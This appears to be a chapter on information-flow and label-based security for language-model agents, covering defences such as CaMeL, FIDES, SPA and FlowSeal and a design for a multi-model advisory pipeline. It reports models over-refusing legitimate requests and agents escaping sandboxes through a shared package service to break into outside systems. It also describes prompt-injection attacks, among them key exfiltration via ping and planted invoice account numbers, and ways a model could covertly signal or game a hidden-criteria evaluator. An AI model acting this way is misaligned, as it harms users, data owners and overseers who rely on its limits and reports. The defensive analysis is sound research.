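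The counting machines don't have this property. Suppose a machine's count is even, Ann enters a message, and Cath's stop signal arrives immediately after. The machine has not had time to send a balancing message, so it reports "odd" where it would have reported "even" without her message. Generalized noninterference does not rule this out, because in another possible run the machine did send the balancing message.

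A machine that is harmless by itself can thus fail restrictiveness because of what somebody might later connect to it. This is reasonable if different teams build the parts and nobody can analyse the whole. But restrictiveness doesn't depend on how likely each output is. McLean states that his criticisms of generalized noninterference apply to restrictiveness too, so a designer could connect restrictive parts correctly and still have a machine that prints the password half the time.

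Filling in the details of a design can also introduce a leak. Engineers often start with a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them step by step, but Ryan warns in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that security properties tend not to survive this process. For example, a specification may let a machine print either the password or any other string, without giving probabilities. It satisfies nondeducibility because any string could appear whatever the password is. A program that always prints the password meets this specification but reveals the password.

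## Label tracking around language-model agents, 2023–2026

A language-model agent works in a loop in which the model requests a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and the model requests another call or gives its answer. The agent may read a stranger's email in one round and send money in the next. Since 2023, researchers have labeled what such agents read and checked those labels before each action, treating the model much as Bell and LaPadula treated an untrusted program.

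### Why the model can't guard itself

Letting the model enforce the rules would be simpler. Developers can train it to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's come first, the user's come second, and text in a web page has no authority. They can also use a second model to approve or reject the first one's proposed actions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that neither arrangement gives a dependable reference monitor. Nobody can state precisely which actions a model will allow after which history, so nobody can prove that it enforces a policy. An attacker can also interfere with the check by writing text that either model reads. Persistent attackers have consistently got past models trained to keep instructions apart from data. Such training is still useful because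 it reduces bad requests, but the trained model does not meet Anderson's 1972 requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and completely analysable.

The paper's alternative is to check the model's requests in ordinary software, which can also have gaps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it mistakenly allowed "ping", which tests whether another computer responds, to run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in an address for ping to look up, and the lookup would send the keys to the attacker's server.

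A more serious case happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents running in separate sandboxes, or closed-off environments, were allowed to download software packages through a shared service. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the wider internet, then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The package service was the kind of channel Lampson described, one that programs use to communicate though it was not designed for communication.

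### One label for the whole context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) begins with the simplest way to add labels, which is to give every message in the context one label for secrecy and another for integrity. Untrusted dominates trusted in the integrity ordering, as in Sandhu's combined lattice. The model's output gets the join of all the labels in its context, by Denning's rule for anything computed from several sources.

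For secrecy, a label can be the set of people allowed to read something, and the join of two labels is the set of people in both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

The join is safe because any part of the context may influence any part of the output, but it soon leaves the agent unable to act. Suppose Ann asks her agent to look at a client's website and then book a meeting room. Her request is trusted, but the website is not. Once the website's text is in the context, everything the model produces is labeled untrusted, including the decision to book a room, which Ann made before the agent read anything. If the policy allows bookings only from trusted decisions, the agent has to stop. This label creep happens faster than with ADEPT-50's files because the whole context is treated as one container.

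In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to lower the label of an output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for the messages that influenced the model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can omit the labels of the other messages because the model did not receive them the second time. However, the system had to examine those messages to judge them unimportant, so the choice itself may reveal something about them. Denning's implicit flows similarly pass information through a decision without copying the data.

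### Two models instead of one

In April 2023, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had already suggested a different approach that keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. His "Dual LLM" (large language model) pattern uses two models. The main model can call tools, while a quarantined model without tool access reads the untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. To send Ann a summary of a web page, the main model requests a message whose body is "variable 1", and the software fills in the text. Instructions hidden in the page may spoil the summary, but they can't make the main model call another tool.

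CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this into a programming system. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that CaMeL's main model turns the user's request into code before seeing any data, and the quarantined model interprets the data while the code runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks those records. These policies are necessary because a correct plan can still use a bad value. For example, an agent that pays an invoice as its user asked will pay a thief if the thief supplied the account number.

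The two-model pattern is enough for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, in which the same tool calls work whatever the data is. They sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office worker's email, bank, travel and chat tools, and found that in over 40 percent of the banking and chat tasks, the main model needs some information about the data before it can choose its next step.

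### A meeting request, step by step

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that lets the main model receive information a little at a time. In one example, the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The main model calls the email tool. The emails are untrusted and the context is trusted so far, so FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the model only its name. It does this only when a result would raise the context's label, so the model can read trusted results directly.
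2. The main model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to true or false and stores it in a second variable.
3. The main model opens the second variable and reads "true". Its context now contains untrusted information, but only one bit of it.
4. The main model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The answer goes into a third variable, which stays closed.
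5. The main model requests a calendar event with the third variable as its content. Before the tool runs, ordinary software compares the labels with the policy.

A strict policy would block the last step, because an untrusted bit influenced the decision. FIDES therefore adds the type of each value to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a true-or-false bit, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. The policy can then allow an untrusted bit while blocking untrusted text.

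If an email contains an instruction to forward Ann's inbox to a stranger, the main model never reads it. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only output true or false or fill in the fields of an event. The attacker can still put a bogus meeting in Ann's calendar, because the true-or-false value and the event details both come from the email.

Under a second rule, the agent may send information only if every recipient is authorised to read it. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let most sending tools run if the call satisfied either this rule or the rule that the decision to send must be trusted. Ann could therefore deliberately send a confidential file to someone new, but a stranger's email couldn't make her agent do so.

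### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. FIDES without its policy checks let 21 through, because the main model could still open variables and follow the instructions in them. With the checks on, no injections succeeded.

The zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo counted but the researchers rejected after inspecting them by hand. This seems reasonable, since the benchmark sometimes counts a forbidden tool call as a success even when the policy check has blocked it. The test used only one kind of attack. The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used that kind of field, and a real deployment would have no such list of attacks. They left out the software that forces the quarantined model's answers into a fixed format, so the results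 don't measure the protection it gives in the meeting example.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table averages the completion rates for AgentDojo's four environments when nobody is attacking.

| Agent and model | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
| Basic agent, o1 | 84% | 44% |
| FIDES, o1 | 78% | 61% |

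Label checks halve the number of tasks the basic agent completes. FIDES recovers some of the loss, especially with o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables. Some of FIDES's remaining failures are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

### Leaks through the choice of action

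Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. If the same sequence of tool calls runs from two starting states with identical public data but different secrets, explicit secrecy requires the public data to be identical afterwards too, so secret text can't end up in a public place.

The definition of explicit secrecy never compares two different sequences of calls. Suppose an agent reads Company A's plan and then fetches one public web page if the plan mentions a takeover and another if it doesn't. Neither sequence copies anything from the plan, so both satisfy explicit secrecy, but anyone who can see which page the agent fetched learns whether the plan mentions a takeover.

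Noninterference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive. Under it, an agent that had called a tool that may read secrets could essentially no longer call any tool that may write to a public place. Their choice is sensible for stopping most prompt injections, which try to send out data or trigger an action. It is less suitable if the model itself might signal deliberately, since a model that chooses its own tool calls can encode a message in them in many ways. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same context, and it doesn't cover timing.

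### Plans that software can check in advance

Denning could find implicit flows by examining a program's branches, but a model's weights have no branches to examine in this way. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, therefore has the main model write a complete plan for each request, as a program with visible branches, before any tool runs. The planning language has only six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. Software then works out the label of every value in the plan. If a condition depends on an untrusted value, every step inside that branch becomes untrusted too, as in Fenton's Data Mark Machine. SPA rejects a plan that breaks the policy and doesn't let the model try again, because repeated feedback could help a bad plan get through.

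SPA also keeps labels between requests. Suppose a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains a thief's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. The main model then sees only a description of the saved invoice. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number still has Monday's untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject it.

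Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. Turning on the label checks reduced the completion rate from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on a version they had divided into linked requests. Even without the checks, attacks succeeded in only 4 of 949 runs of the ordinary tasks, because writing the plan before reading any data had already stopped nearly all of them. The checks prevented those four. These results probably understate the checks' value, since the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's attack rarely tests whether stored data can cause harm later.

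An existing programming language can do some of this checking. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require the agent to act by writing Haskell programs. Haskell's types describe what a program may do as well as what data it handles. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called Trusted, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create such values. If the agent writes a program that tries to add an invented entry, the program fails the type check and never runs.

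The Elba system handles secrecy and integrity labels with an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label for each computation, much like ADEPT-50's high-water mark. A program can start a second agent in a separate computation and get back a sealed result. The separate computation's label rises as it reads, but receiving the sealed result does not raise the program's label. Elba lets the second agent use any tools its current label permits, and Willison's pattern is the special case in which that agent has no tools.

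Zhou and colleagues found that, without any policy, four current models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks on its chat tasks. They therefore simulated a worse attack by forcing the second agent to carry out the attacker's text. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without label policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The benchmark had scored 29 of the runs with policies as violations, but the researchers reviewed these and found the scores were wrong. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351. Forcing the agent to comply tests the policies better than the standard attacks do, because the result doesn't depend on whether a particular trick works on a particular model.

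### Getting past a refusal

These completion rates count every refusal as a failure, but an agent could ask its user for permission instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many agents without label tracking already ask before any consequential action, so it is unfair to compare them, with unlimited human help, to a label-tracking agent that gets none. They propose counting how often each agent has to ask. By this measure, basic label tracking reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

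Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the main model about the labels and policies, so that the model can take them into account when planning. The model must also explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 percent more tasks with no human help. The approval count covers only tasks that the agent completed, and assumes that the user would have approved every request.

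Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means treating it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who misses a hidden eleventh task has approved that too.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with a log of completed actions, because some rules depend on history. A refund may require a manager's earlier approval, and a payment may be allowed only if nobody has made it already. Labels alone can't express such rules, just as fixed clearances couldn't express Brewer and Nash's policy. When APPA refuses a call, it can tell the agent which earlier step is missing or request one-time approval for that exact call.

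The agent can also read untrusted text in a branch, a copy of the conversation that the system later discards. For example, the branch might read a public bug report and return only a ticket number and a severity chosen from a fixed list. The branch starts with the label of the original conversation, since otherwise the agent could use it to remove the labels from secrets it had already read. An attacker who hijacks the branch can still make it return the wrong severity, because the fixed format only restricts which answers are possible. Whoever deploys the system must therefore decide whether to trust the answer.

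APPA completed between 64 and 91 percent of tasks, depending on the test and the model, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, though those runs repeated only 44 task designs. On simulated company work with one model, completion fell from 88 percent to 56.5 percent without the branches and to 35 percent without the suggested remedies. APPA also did much better than FIDES on these tasks, but this is weak evidence that its design is better, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out some of the rules that the tests scored, such as the required order of steps.

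### A model that decides what to release

A label shows where information came from, but not whether a particular sentence reveals it. An agent that has read Ann's medical records should still be able to tell a colleague that she is free on Tuesday. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a second model to judge whether a message reveals protected information. In their system, FlowSeal, ordinary software intercepts every outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the software sends the records and the proposed message to the second model, which answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

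This model is a declassifier, in the same position as Bell and LaPadula's trusted subjects. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the declassifier wrongly outputs SAFE. Like the Basic Security Theorem, this result follows almost directly from the system's design, since every message has to pass the check. The protection depends on how often the declassifier makes this error.

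In tests with eight kinds of attack, outsiders obtained between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items. FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best defence that relied on prompts alone. FlowSeal added about two cents to the cost of a run and 37 percent to the delay. The researchers also tested replacing the declassifier with a fixed answer. Leakage under one attack rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent when the answer was always SAFE, and the agent completed no harmless tasks when it was always BLOCKED.

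FlowSeal was much worse than four prompt-based defences at releasing information when it should. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it completed 32.7 percent of the disclosures, while the other defences completed between 61 and 86 percent. It also asked for consent less often.

The tests also excluded prompt injection, although an outsider may have influenced the wording of messages the declassifier reads. The declassifier's verdicts can also leak information. An outsider who gets the agent to send a guess about Ann's records, and sees whether the message arrives, may learn whether the guess was close, much as each answer from a password checker reveals a little about the password.

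### Labels finer than the join

Variables, second agents and temporary branches divide the work among several contexts, so each join covers less text. Within a single context, nobody has a reliable way to compute a label lower than the join. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open problem and suggests three research directions.

One option is to replace all-or-nothing labels with labels that record how much information an output carries about each input, which would use methods for measuring leakage in bits. Even a small amount can be harmful, because one bit can determine whether an agent makes a payment.

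Another method is to remove or change an input and measure how the agent's actions change. This resembles the comparison of runs in Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, but that definition covers every possible input, while an experiment covers only a few. A malicious email might change the agent's actions even if altering a harmless email in the same place did not.

The third direction is to study the model's internal workings until researchers can describe them as an algorithm, then track labels through that algorithm as Denning did through programs. Errors in the description could make the labels wrong.

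Developers also have to decide how much text should share a label. Programs have variables and files, but a model's context is a continuous stream of tokens, or short pieces of text, and token boundaries don't show where one source ends and another begins. Existing message boundaries are a practical choice, and an agent that browses the web could label text by the site it came from. A digital signature can confirm that source, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that it doesn't establish that the text is safe or correct.

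## Reading rules for a pipeline of AI roles

The agents in these experiments mostly worked alone for one user. A firm that divides its work among several language models also has to decide what each of them may read. Suppose the advisory firm sets up a pipeline for its two oil companies. One planner drafts plans for Oil-A and another for Oil-B. An evaluator scores each draft against criteria that the firm hides, so that the planners can't tailor their drafts to them. An executor carries out plans with tools such as a web browser and a booking system, and an auditor checks the records. The firm has five requirements:

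1. Planners never read the criteria.
2. No planner instance holds both clients' data.
3. The executor carries out only approved plans, and text from the web cannot choose its actions.
4. The evaluator's verdict returns to the planner.
5. The auditor reads everything.

Each requirement is reasonable, but two of them, returning the verdict and letting the auditor read everything, conflict with rules the firm needs to meet the others.

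### Roles, objects and labels

Three categories are enough for secrecy: A for Oil-A's information, B for Oil-B's and K for the criteria. The labels need no levels, so each is a set of these categories.

The evaluator and the executor each run in a separate session for each client, where a session is one run of a model with its own context. If a single evaluator session read both clients' plans, its verdict on Oil-A's plan might depend on Oil-B's plan. The table shows the access the firm grants to Oil-A's half of the pipeline. Oil-B's half is the same with the names swapped.

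| Role | Oil-A's files {A} | Oil-B's files {B} | Criteria {K} | Drafts for Oil-A {A} | Assessments of those drafts {A, K} | Approved plans for Oil-A {A} | Web pages { } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for Oil-A {A} | read | none | none | read, write | none | read | none |
| Planner for Oil-B {B} | none | read | none | none | none | none | none |
| Evaluator, Oil-A session {A, K} | read | none | read | read | read, write | none | none |
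| Executor, Oil-A session {A} | none | none | none | none | none | read | only through a quarantined model |
| Auditor {A, B, K} | read | read | read | read | read | read | read |

A small ordinary program, the gate, connects the roles. When a draft passes its assessment, the gate copies the draft into the store of approved plans. It also sends the planner the verdict. Other ordinary software checks every access and records it in a log for the auditor.

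### A rule for each requirement

No single model covers the whole list.

| Requirement | Rule | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planners never read the criteria | No planner's label contains K | Bell–LaPadula |
| No planner holds both clients' data | No planner's label contains both A and B | Brewer–Nash, or Sandhu's lattice |
| Only approved plans run | The executor takes plans only from a store that the gate alone can write to | Type enforcement, Clark–Wilson |
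| Web text cannot choose actions | The executor never reads text with a low integrity label | Biba |
| The verdict returns to the planner | Information about the criteria reaches planners only through the gate | Rushby's policies of permitted paths |
| The auditor reads everything | The auditor's label is {A, B, K} | Bell–LaPadula, but Sandhu's lattice forbids it |

Hiding the criteria is the easiest part. The simple security property stops planners from opening the file, and the *-property stops the evaluator from copying it into anything a planner can read. A planner may still guess the criteria, and no access rule prevents this because the guess uses no information from the file. *PaperGym* (2026), a project on training models to write research plans, measured how guessable such criteria are. A language model read each question with its scoring criteria and judged which criteria anyone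 could infer from the question alone.

Keeping clients separate requires a history of accesses only if planners can choose their work. If the firm assigns each session to one client at the start, fixed labels are enough. If sessions take jobs from a common queue, the system has to record what each has opened, as in Brewer and Nash's model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without such a record. An agent reads an overview that partners may see and then a confidential internal report. Its user then asks it to send a summary of both to an outside partner. Each read looks safe, and only the record of the whole session shows that sending the summary would be a violation.

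For execution, the firm needs integrity labels as well. Girrens and Wang pair Bell–LaPadula's rules for secrecy with Biba's for integrity. Drafts start at Low because nobody has checked them, and approved plans are High. Biba's rules would not let the evaluator, which reads Low drafts, write a High plan. The gate is therefore a certified procedure in Clark and Wilson's sense, and it must copy the exact draft that the evaluator read, so that no one can alter a plan after its approval. The High label is still only as reliable as the evaluator's judgement, and the labels do not protect the evaluator from a draft that contains an instruction to approve it.

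The executor could be an ordinary program instead of a model. Shim and colleagues describe an earlier system, *f*-Secure, that pairs a planning model with a rule-based executor so that untrusted data cannot corrupt the planning. This design suits plans precise enough to run as programs.

The executor's tools cause another conflict that isn't on the firm's list. A web search sends text out of the firm. If the executor searches for drilling rigs near a particular field, the search company learns where Oil-A may want to drill. The *-property forbids every such search, because the executor works at {A} and the web is at { }. The firm could require each plan to list its searches word for word, so that approval covers them too. Whoever approves a plan then also releases information to the public, and has to judge both the plan and what its searches reveal.

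### How much a verdict reveals

The evaluator's session has the label {A, K} and the planner's has {A}, so the *-property forbids the evaluator from sending the planner anything, even the word "fail". Even that word would violate noninterference, because if the firm changed the criteria and the same draft then failed instead of passing, the planner would learn something about the criteria.

The firm wants this flow, so it must permit a path from the criteria through the evaluator and the gate to the planner. A policy of permitted paths prevents information from bypassing the gate but doesn't limit what passes through it. The firm can set that limit using a measure of leakage. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) uses the term "bounding problem" for deciding whether a system's leakage stays below a given constant. The firm can find an upper limit on this gate's leakage by counting.

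Suppose each verdict can take m different values and the planner makes n submissions. The planner sees one of at most mⁿ sequences of verdicts, so the min-entropy leakage is at most

log₂(mⁿ) = n × log₂ m bits.

The limit holds even if the planner chooses each draft in the light of earlier verdicts.

| Form of the verdict | Possible values | Limit for one verdict | Limit for 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
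| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits | about 133 bits |
| Comment of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 words | 100,000²⁰⁰ | about 3,300 bits | about 66,400 bits |

Real comments carry far less information than the maximum, because most sequences of 200 words are nonsense. But the gate can't measure how much of a sensible comment comes from the criteria, so the firm can't rely on a lower figure. The limits also don't count information carried by timing. If the evaluator takes longer over drafts that nearly pass, the delay gives the planner extra information, unless the gate releases verdicts on a fixed schedule.

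Even 20 bits of pass/fail feedback can reveal all the criteria. Suppose there are 20 features a plan might need, and a draft passes if it has all the ones the criteria require. The planner submits 20 drafts, each leaving out just one feature, a different one each time. A draft fails exactly when the missing feature is required, so the planner learns the full list of required features.

The firm can prevent this by ending the process at the first pass, while still allowing the planner up to 20 attempts. The planner then either passes on one of those attempts or never passes, which leaves only 21 possible histories. The limit falls to log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

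Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Organisers keep the correct answers hidden and publish each entrant's score on some of them. *The Ladder* (2015) simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, each 0 or 1, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. An attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The public score rises, but the attacker's entries still do no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. A planner could similarly learn to pass the evaluator without writing better plans. The remedy in *The Ladder* is to publish a new score only when an entry clearly beats the entrant's previous best.

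*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes a similar design for course assignments. Students may use AI freely but submit their programs to a server with hidden tests. The server gives everyone the same number of attempts and returns only coarse results, such as pass or fail or a broad range for speed. It never reveals which test cases failed, and final grades depend on separate tests. The advisory firm could likewise keep some criteria out of the verdicts and use them only for final approval.

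Some benchmarks for AI agents already combine hidden criteria with returned verdicts. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an evaluator in an isolated environment checks work against a rubric that the agent can't open. An agent allowed only one submission gets no diagnostic feedback. If two are allowed and the first fails, the agent gets feedback based on the rubric and may revise its work once. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) deliberately uses feedback to teach hidden criteria. It selects rules that a model does not recover without feedback but can partly work out from it. Whether such feedback counts as a leak depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn.

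### An evaluator that has to keep a secret

If the firm lets the evaluator write comments, it relies on the evaluator to leave out confidential information. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well models keep confidences. In each scenario, the agent represents one party, knows some of that party's private facts, and talks to another party who tries to get them. For example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know. A second model plays the buyer and asks for the lowest price.

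Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core scenarios with three prompts each, and repeated the runs with five random seeds. They counted a run as harmful if the agent leaked a private fact, broke its instructions in certain other ways, or refused something its own side wanted. Nine models had average harm rates between 5.5 and 19.5 percent. GLM-4.6 averaged 46 percent, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B averaged between 54 and 75 percent.

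The high rates came mostly from refusals. The table shows how often three of the failures occurred in the core scenarios and in 24 scenarios that Li and Shi wrote later. Two of the nine models with low harm rates have no results for the later scenarios.

| Models and scenarios | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a private fact | Gave away a private limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with low harm rates, core | 14% | 12% | 2% |
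| The same group, later scenarios | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Three with high harm rates, core | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| The same three, later scenarios | 82% | 1% | 0% |

One of the three prompts gave the agents seven rules for keeping confidences. In a single set of runs, these rules lowered the harm rate of Qwen3-32B from 25 to 12 percent but raised that of GPT-5-mini from 44 to 76 percent. Li and Shi also trained smaller models to keep confidences. These models generally improved on either leaks or refusals but got worse on the other, and Li and Shi concluded that the tradeoff is structural. Failed attempts with models of 8 billion parameters are weak evidence for that conclusion. The other party was also a model, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

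The results are still a good reason not to let the evaluator write freely to a planner. The evaluator has to discuss the draft without revealing the criteria, and a planner whose goal is to pass has an incentive to probe for them. This is hard even when the evaluator declines to answer. If it says it can't discuss the safety criterion, it reveals that there is one, so one of the seven rules is to decline without naming the subject. If the gate forwards only "pass" or "fail", the one-bit limit holds whatever else the evaluator writes.

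### Rules that a role has never heard of

A role can also leak confidential information because nobody told it the information was confidential. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a secret project called Titan. A research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and mentions the fix in an email. Neither agent broke a rule it knew of. The log would have looked the same to the marketing agent if Titan had been public, so no check that uses only that agent's information can reliably catch the mistake.

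Wu and Gong built 200 office workflows for 17 agents. In 160 risky cases, completing the task would violate a policy, and the other 40 were legitimate. Each agent's prompt described only the data policies of its own department. All eight models they tested violated policies, from 13.8 percent of the risky cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

They then added software outside the models that attached a signed label to each piece of data. Before an agent sent anything, the software checked with the department that owned the data whether the recipient could have it, and blocked the action if not. This reduced violations to between 3.1 and 6.2 percent. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the software did not recognise which data an agent's text referred to.

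The exact numbers should be treated with caution. The paper's breakdown by type of violation implies a rate of about 4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, well below the stated total. The software also had a complete register of 82 types of data, which must have helped. In another test, it caught 96 percent of violations, but its reported accuracy implies that it also blocked about ten of the 40 legitimate cases.

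But the difference with and without the software is too large for these problems to explain, at least for the models that violated policies most often. This suggests that in the oil companies' pipeline, the firm should keep the label attached to the plan and have software check it whenever the executor uses a tool, rather than rely on telling the executor what Oil-A considers confidential.

### A coordinator for both clients

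Suppose Oil-A and Oil-B both want to hire the same drilling rig in May. A coordinator could resolve the clash by reading both plans, but it would then need the label {A, B}, which in Sandhu's lattice is the forbidden top label, SYSHIGH.

The auditor needs the same label but is easier to accommodate, because it only reads and its reports can go to a compliance officer who may see everything. The firm can exempt it from the wall's read rule and still apply the *-property, so that it writes nothing a planner or executor can read. The coordinator is useful only if it answers the planners, so it needs an exemption from both rules. A language model with both exemptions could pass Oil-B's plans to Oil-A's planner in the wording of any message.

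The firm could replace the coordinator with a small booking program that reports only whether the rig is free on a given day, so each answer reveals at most one bit. In Wu and Gong's software, departments similarly give only true-or-false answers about their data.

Leaked bits add up over repeated queries, as Wu and Gong warn. Oil-A's planner can ask about each of the 31 days in May and learn exactly when Oil-B has booked the rig. If it can ask only how many days are taken, the answer is a number from 0 to 31, which reveals at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. But a count of 12 isn't enough to pick a free day. Any useful coordination reveals something about the other client, so the firm has to decide which questions are worth answering and limit how often each planner may ask them.

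### What counts as one analyst

The Chinese Wall restricts what one subject may read over time, so the firm needs to know when two accesses belong to the same subject. Brewer and Nash treat the person as the subject, rather than the program. In a pipeline, at least three things could count as the subject.

| The subject is | What its access history covers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| a session | everything in one context | misses what stored memory carries into the next session |
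| a stored memory | every session that reads or writes the memory | requires the firm to find every place where information persists |
| the model | every session that uses the same weights | bars one model from serving two competitors, even if nothing passes between its sessions |

Treating the whole model as the subject is too strict. Even if Oil-A's planner and Oil-B's planner run on the same weights, reading Oil-A's files in one session changes nothing in the other. Under that rule, the firm would have to buy a different model for each competitor, even though no information flows between the sessions.

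Treating each session as the subject is too lax if anything persists after the session ends. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group and keeps a shared playbook of methods. One scientist's experiments shape the playbook. When a colleague asks in a separate session what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished work.

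Memory can also affect what people disclose. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), simulated users had up to 80 sessions with an assistant. By the later sessions, more private information leaked with assistants that had memory than with those that didn't, for every model tested. Filters reduced the leakage but also made the help worse.

Stored memory is therefore the best match for Brewer and Nash's analyst. Sessions that share a memory should share one row in the history matrix, and a session that starts without stored memory should get a new row. In Sandhu's terms, the memory corresponds to the user and the session to the subject. A session that loads a memory is like an analyst who joins from a rival firm, so it should start with the memory's label.

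The same choice determines how the gate should count submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that the protection in *The Ladder* fails if one entrant can open unlimited accounts and use a new one for every entry. Similarly, if the gate gives each new planner session 20 submissions and the sessions share notes, they can together learn more than the limit of 20 bits. The gate therefore has to count submissions across all sessions that share a memory.

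### Can a model change sides?

Under Brewer and Nash's rules, once Ann has read Oil-A's files, she can never read Oil-B's. The rule fits people because they can't forget on request. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that artificial agents need not have this limitation, since separate instances of a model can hold private information and commit to forgetting it.

One of their examples is the sale of a secret. The buyer wants to inspect the secret before paying, but the seller fears that the buyer will then refuse to pay. If the buyer is certain to forget the secret when it declines the deal, the seller can safely allow the inspection. By the same reasoning, the firm could clear a planner's context after it finishes its work for Oil-A and then assign it to Oil-B.

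This seems right for a model with no other storage, but an agent also keeps information outside its context. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) explains that a private fact may pass from a conversation into a summary, a search index, a linked document or a profile. Even after someone deletes all of these, the agent may find the fact again with its tools. Schlegel and Sun recognise that software may also keep hidden copies. They suggest trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that let outsiders verify what code is running, but note that attackers have extracted information from such environments through timing and memory access patterns.

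So before Oil-B's work begins, the firm has to check that:

- the new session loads no memory, summary or index that a session for Oil-A wrote;
- its label keeps it from opening Oil-A's files, drafts or logs through any tool;
- no session for Oil-A has left information in a place that Oil-B's planner can read.

The *-property ensures the last condition, provided that none of Oil-A's information has left through the permitted paths. The other conditions depend on complete labels and on software that controls every tool.

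If all three hold, the new session never had Oil-A's information. The firm has in effect hired a second analyst with the same education, so it is misleading to say that the planner changed sides. The wall is then much cheaper to staff, because the firm can start another session instead of hiring another analyst.

Oil-A may still want proof that the firm kept nothing, and an empty context does not prove it. The firm's log can show which files each session opened and where it wrote, but Oil-A has to trust that log unless it can verify the software that produced it. The argument also fails if the firm trains its model on records of Oil-A's sessions, because the weights may then carry Oil-A's information into every later session, including those for Oil-B.

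## Where trained models break the assumptions

In access-control terms, a model's weights are an object that every session reads. The advisory firm's access table has no column for them. That was harmless while the firm didn't train the model, but it would matter if the firm trained the model on Oil-A's files so that the planner could use their contents without rereading them each time.

### The label on the weights

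Rushby's reference monitor assumptions require an action's result to depend only on objects the acting party is allowed to observe. Oil-B's sessions break this rule if they run on weights trained on Oil-A's files.

Training computes a model's weights from all the training data, so under Denning's rule for computed values, the weights take the join of all the labels on that data.

| Training data | Label on the weights | Sessions that may use the model |
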